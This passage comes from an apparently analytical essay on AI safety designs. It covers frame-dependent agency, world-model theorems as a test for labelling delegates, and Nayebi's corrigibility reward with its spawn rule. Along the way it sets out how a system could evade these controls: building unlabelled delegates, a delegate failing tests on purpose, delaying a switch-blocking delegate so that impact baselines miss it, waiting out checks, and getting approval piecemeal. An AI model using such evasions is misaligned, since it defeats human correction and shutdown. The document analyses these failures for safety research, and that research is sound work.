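Caution makes an LCDT agent less useful, pushing it towards the near-powerlessness Collman described. How much useful work it could still do depends on the job and on how many tools the designers can approve, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question.

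*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* contains a different kind of objection. Abel and colleagues break agency down into four properties, and argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice to decide whether a system has each of them:

- An agent has a boundary, but the boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- An agent is the source of its own actions, but Kenton and colleagues' method for finding that source depends on which variables the observer includes.
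- An agent has a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill.
- An agent adapts, but a policy that always gives the same response to the same input can count as adaptive, because its output changes, or as fixed, because the policy doesn't.

The designers of a power penalty have to settle whether the stick belongs to the person. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

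Even if agency depends on a frame of reference, designers could choose one and keep to it. Speed depends on one too, and speed limits work because everybody measures speed relative to the road. The danger for a severed system is that its learned model may supply the frame, and a different frame may make a better plan available.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) suggests why changing the description has such a large effect. On its account, describing something as an agent means leaving out some of the physical links that would otherwise explain its behaviour. Modelling a person as a decision node leaves those links out, and modelling the same person as nerves and muscles puts them back. Designers who want the system to keep treating the person as an agent must therefore stop it from planning with a more detailed and, in an ordinary sense, more accurate description.

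### Marks a capable delegate may be unable to shed

Some mathematical results also suggest that a workable rule is possible. A system that gains from unlabelled delegates has an incentive to make them capable, and some kinds of capability may leave evidence that a delegate can't hide.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system able to make good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that produces its data. The proof includes a method for recovering that model. An experimenter changes the surroundings in many ways, mixes the changes in different proportions and notes where the system's best decision switches. These switching points determine the model's causal structure and probabilities. If the system's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, the recovered model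 contains an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small.

This result covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the surroundings, such as labelling an image. So it excludes the mouse on the ice, whose choice changes its position, and most of the delegates that a severed system would have reason to build.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that act in pursuit of many goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. One example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice is evidence of which option is more likely to work. An experimenter can work out how likely each action is to lead to each result by posing many either-or goals like this.

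Suppose the system can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, the experimenter can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.75 for two-step goals, 0.11 for 51 steps and 0.03 for 501. The two-step bound reveals very little, but the bound tightens as plans get longer. A system that can carry out long plans must therefore contain accurate information about the consequences of its actions, even if nobody designed it to have a world model.

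A classification rule could apply the procedure to each candidate and label it an agent if the procedure produces an accurate model. Freezing a delegate's policy wouldn't help it escape the rule, because the procedure needs only a fixed policy that responds to goals. The rule would work best on delegates that can do many long tasks, which are probably the most dangerous kind.

The theorem applies only to delegates that can pursue a wide enough variety of goals, but a system needs a delegate for a particular job. A delegate built to open one door or win one election might be very good at that job and still do poorly on the test goals. A general delegate could also fail the test goals on purpose. It would then not meet the theorem's conditions during the test, so the experimenter could recover a poor model from a capable system.

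Simple tools may not carry the mark. Richens and colleagues prove that a system's behaviour may reveal nothing about these probabilities if the system is good only at goals it must achieve with its next step. A severed system might combine many such tools to do a long job. The assembly might contain a world model, but a rule applied to each tool separately would not detect it.

The rule would also have false alarms. The theorem shows that general competence requires a model, but a system can have a model without being competent or having a goal. A flight simulator, for example, contains a good deal of information about the consequences of actions but has no goal.

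Richens and colleagues assume that the system sees the whole state of a finite world whose rules don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the system sees only in part. This extension makes the result more relevant to real delegates, but it doesn't help with single-purpose ones.

### Designs that rely less on the label

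Designers can avoid some of these problems by making safety depend on something other than a list of agents. Path-specific objectives protect variables that the designers name, and Holtman's planners edit only the system's own computing core. Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, aims for corrigibility, meaning that the system accepts correction and shutdown, and bases his design on how the system treats its off switch.

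In each round of his model, the system can act, propose an action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. Its reward has five parts, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait.

Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the part for waiting from +7 to −7, a loss of 14. In the worst case Nayebi's proof allows for, the system could recover 8 through truthfulness, 3 through low impact and 2 through the task, for a total of 13. So waiting is always better by at least 1.

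The part for waiting depends only on the system's own move, so nobody has to decide what counts as an agent. It also gives some protection against delegates, because the system has to propose each step of building one. This protection depends on how well the person understands the proposals. Someone who would refuse to approve a second robot might approve its motor and legs separately.

The proof is much weaker when the system plans ahead. A future reward might then outweigh an immediate loss, so the margin has to exceed anything the system could gain later. With the weights above and a discount of 0.9 per round, the proof requires a margin of more than 360, but the actual margin is 1. Raising the weights also raises the possible future gains. Nayebi calculates that weights can meet all the conditions only if the discount is below about a third. At a discount of a third, a reward five rounds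 away counts for 1/243 as much as an immediate one.

For more far-sighted systems, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards (capping their size). The cap would have to limit later rewards while preserving the immediate margin between acting and waiting. Shrinking every reward equally wouldn't help, because that margin would shrink too.

Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows with the number of rounds. It is proportional to the errors in the system's learned rewards and planning, multiplied by a factor that reaches about 73,000 after ten rounds with a discount of 0.3. The limit is therefore informative only if the errors are extremely small.

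To cover agents that the system creates, Nayebi adds an action called "spawn", which starts a new process from a piece of code, a set of network weights or a prompt. Every process started this way must also be corrigible, which he guarantees by defining spawn so that the new process inherits the original system's values. This is a descent rule, but it applies only to this action, not to everything the system makes.

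Defining spawn this way makes sense if software controls how new processes start. But Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include moving and writing, so a system could write a program and leave it where somebody will run it, or assemble a robot from parts as Armstrong's system did. If these actions don't count as spawning, nothing in the definition makes the program or robot inherit any values. If they do count, somebody has to recognise when a series of ordinary actions creates an agent. Hudson's definition of corrigibility has the same gap.

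The low-impact part might catch some of these delegates. In the version from February 2026, Nayebi uses a stepwise baseline, the kind that Armstrong's delegate got around. Among other things, he suggests measuring the chance that somebody could switch the system off within one step while the system does nothing. The system's plans don't affect this chance, so the system couldn't lower the penalty the way Armstrong's robot did, by restricting its future actions.

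The system still seems able to evade the comparison by using delay. Suppose it activates a delegate that will block the switch in three turns. Activating the delegate changes nothing within one step. By the time the delegate acts, the switch will be blocked whether or not the system does anything that turn, so the comparison shows no difference. The system would still need a person's approval to build and activate the delegate, and that approval seems to provide most of the protection.

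Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the values a delegate should have inherited. He uses the program P to show that no procedure can then decide, for every possible delegate, whether it will ever break the rules. The practical responses he lists are to restrict which agents people may build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction.

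Instead, he proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps, which a computer can do by running simulations. The definition he wants to verify requires a zero chance of misbehaviour in those steps, but the check in his proof counts an agent as safe if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one in four. A delegate that misbehaved in one run out of ten would tend to pass. Designers could lower the threshold and run more simulations, but no number of sampled runs can establish that the chance is exactly zero.

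A delegate could also wait until the check is over, much as Armstrong's did, and extending the check would only make it wait longer. Designers could repeat the check while the delegate is running, provided they can still switch it off if it fails.
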